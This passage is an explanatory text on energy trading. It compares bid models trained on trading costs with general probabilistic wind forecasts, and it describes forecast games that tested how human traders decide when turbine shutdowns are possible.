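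This is the quantile rule in another form, since the volumes with the lowest past cost are at the 25% quantile of the record. A real model makes the volume depend on the weather forecast, the hour and recent prices, and adjusts that dependence to minimize the total past cost.

The method has one clear advantage when output and penalties are linked. The farm in an earlier section, for example, loses more per missing MWh when the wind is low, so its best bid is about 17 MWh instead of 25. An operator with separate forecasts of output and penalties has to notice this link and model it. A model trained on each hour's actual cost learns the link if there is enough data. The winner of the British competition used a version of this method, but also had the best output forecast.

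Results elsewhere are mixed. Maciejowska and colleagues cite a survey which found that some methods of this kind earned less than the usual approach of forecasting first and then optimising, and needed much more computing power. They also point out, citing Carriere and Kariniotakis (2019), that the outputs can be hard to interpret. A trader who gets 30 MWh from such a model can't tell whether the figure reflects a forecast of little wind or of high penalties for a shortage, and so can't easily spot a mistake.

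A model trained to choose bids also goes out of date when the penalties change. Suppose the farm's model learned to sell 25 MWh when shortages cost €15 per MWh and surpluses €5, and then the two penalties swap. Until the model is retrained, its bids cost the farm €437.50 an hour. An operator with a forecast distribution can switch to the 75% quantile the same day and pay €187.50. Britain's move to a single imbalance price in 2015 would have made bid models trained on the old rules out of date, while the wind forecasts remained as good as before.

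Hirsch and Ziel therefore think training on the decision itself makes most sense when the application is stable. If a company may buy a longer-lasting battery next year, they favour a general forecast. Maciejowska and colleagues add that a general forecast is more practical because many firms buy their forecasts from outside and can't change how the supplier produces them, and because the same forecast often serves trading, generation and risk management, which have different costs.

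Two of the measures in the table above, the variation of errors within a day and the ranking of the hours, are useful for many kinds of storage. Maciejowska and colleagues propose training forecasting models to do well on them, which would suit the forecasts to battery trading in general rather than to one particular battery. They did not test whether this raises profits.

### When people make the decision

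Every test so far gave the forecast to a program that used it as the researchers intended. Human traders may misread a distribution, ignore it or distrust it. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues studied this in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (2022), using a game about an offshore wind farm in storms. Turbines shut down when the wind is too strong, usually at around 25 metres per second, so a farm that is forecast to produce very high output can end up producing none.

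Players chose whether to sell all or half of the farm's expected output. The table shows their earnings in the game's currency.

| Decision | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 × (1 − 2*p*) on average and selling half earns 2,500 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one third. A player who sells everything whenever a shutdown is less likely than not will therefore make the wrong choice when *p* is between a third and a half. At 40%, for example, selling everything earns 1,000 on average and selling half earns 1,500. A player can't tell this from a point forecast that shows no shutdown.

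The 120 players each played 20 cases drawn from real forecasts. In each case, they first saw a single forecast of wind speed and power and made a decision. They then saw a range of possible outcomes for both and could keep or change their decision.

Players earned more after seeing the probabilistic forecasts, and all the highest final scores came from those decisions. The scores also varied less, with the middle half falling within a 33% narrower range. Möhrlen and colleagues see this as a benefit in itself for companies whose traders work in shifts, because bids then depend less on who is on duty.

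The probabilistic forecast did not always help. In one case it showed little uncertainty, so players expected no shutdown and sold everything, but the turbines shut down. Players' comments suggested that they wanted a single best guess drawn inside the range. Few people can trade on a plotted distribution without a rule for converting it into a volume, such as the one-third threshold in this game.

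The game's design makes the size of the gain hard to judge. Players always saw the probabilistic forecast second, so they had more time and information when they made that decision. But people tend to stick to their earlier decisions, which would make the forecast look less useful than it is. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa (2021) acknowledged this weakness in *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience*. The game was also open to the public after its launch at an industry workshop, so not all the players were traders.

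A second experiment, set at a wind farm in hilly terrain, fixes the order problem by randomizing which type of forecast players see first. Each player makes 20 decisions with only the single forecast and 20 with only the probabilistic one, in separate blocks. After each decision, players rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Möhrlen and colleagues also want to see how players react after the forecast warns of a shutdown that doesn't happen. A trader who sold half, lost 2,500 of possible income and now trusts the warnings less may sell everything the next time, even though selling half is still the right choice at the same probability. Möhrlen and colleagues were still recruiting players when they described the experiment.

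A trader who reads distributions well may still be unable to use them at work. Möhrlen and colleagues report that the energy management systems in use accept only one value for each period. A company with such a system has to convert the distribution into a single number, and whoever does this needs to know the penalties.
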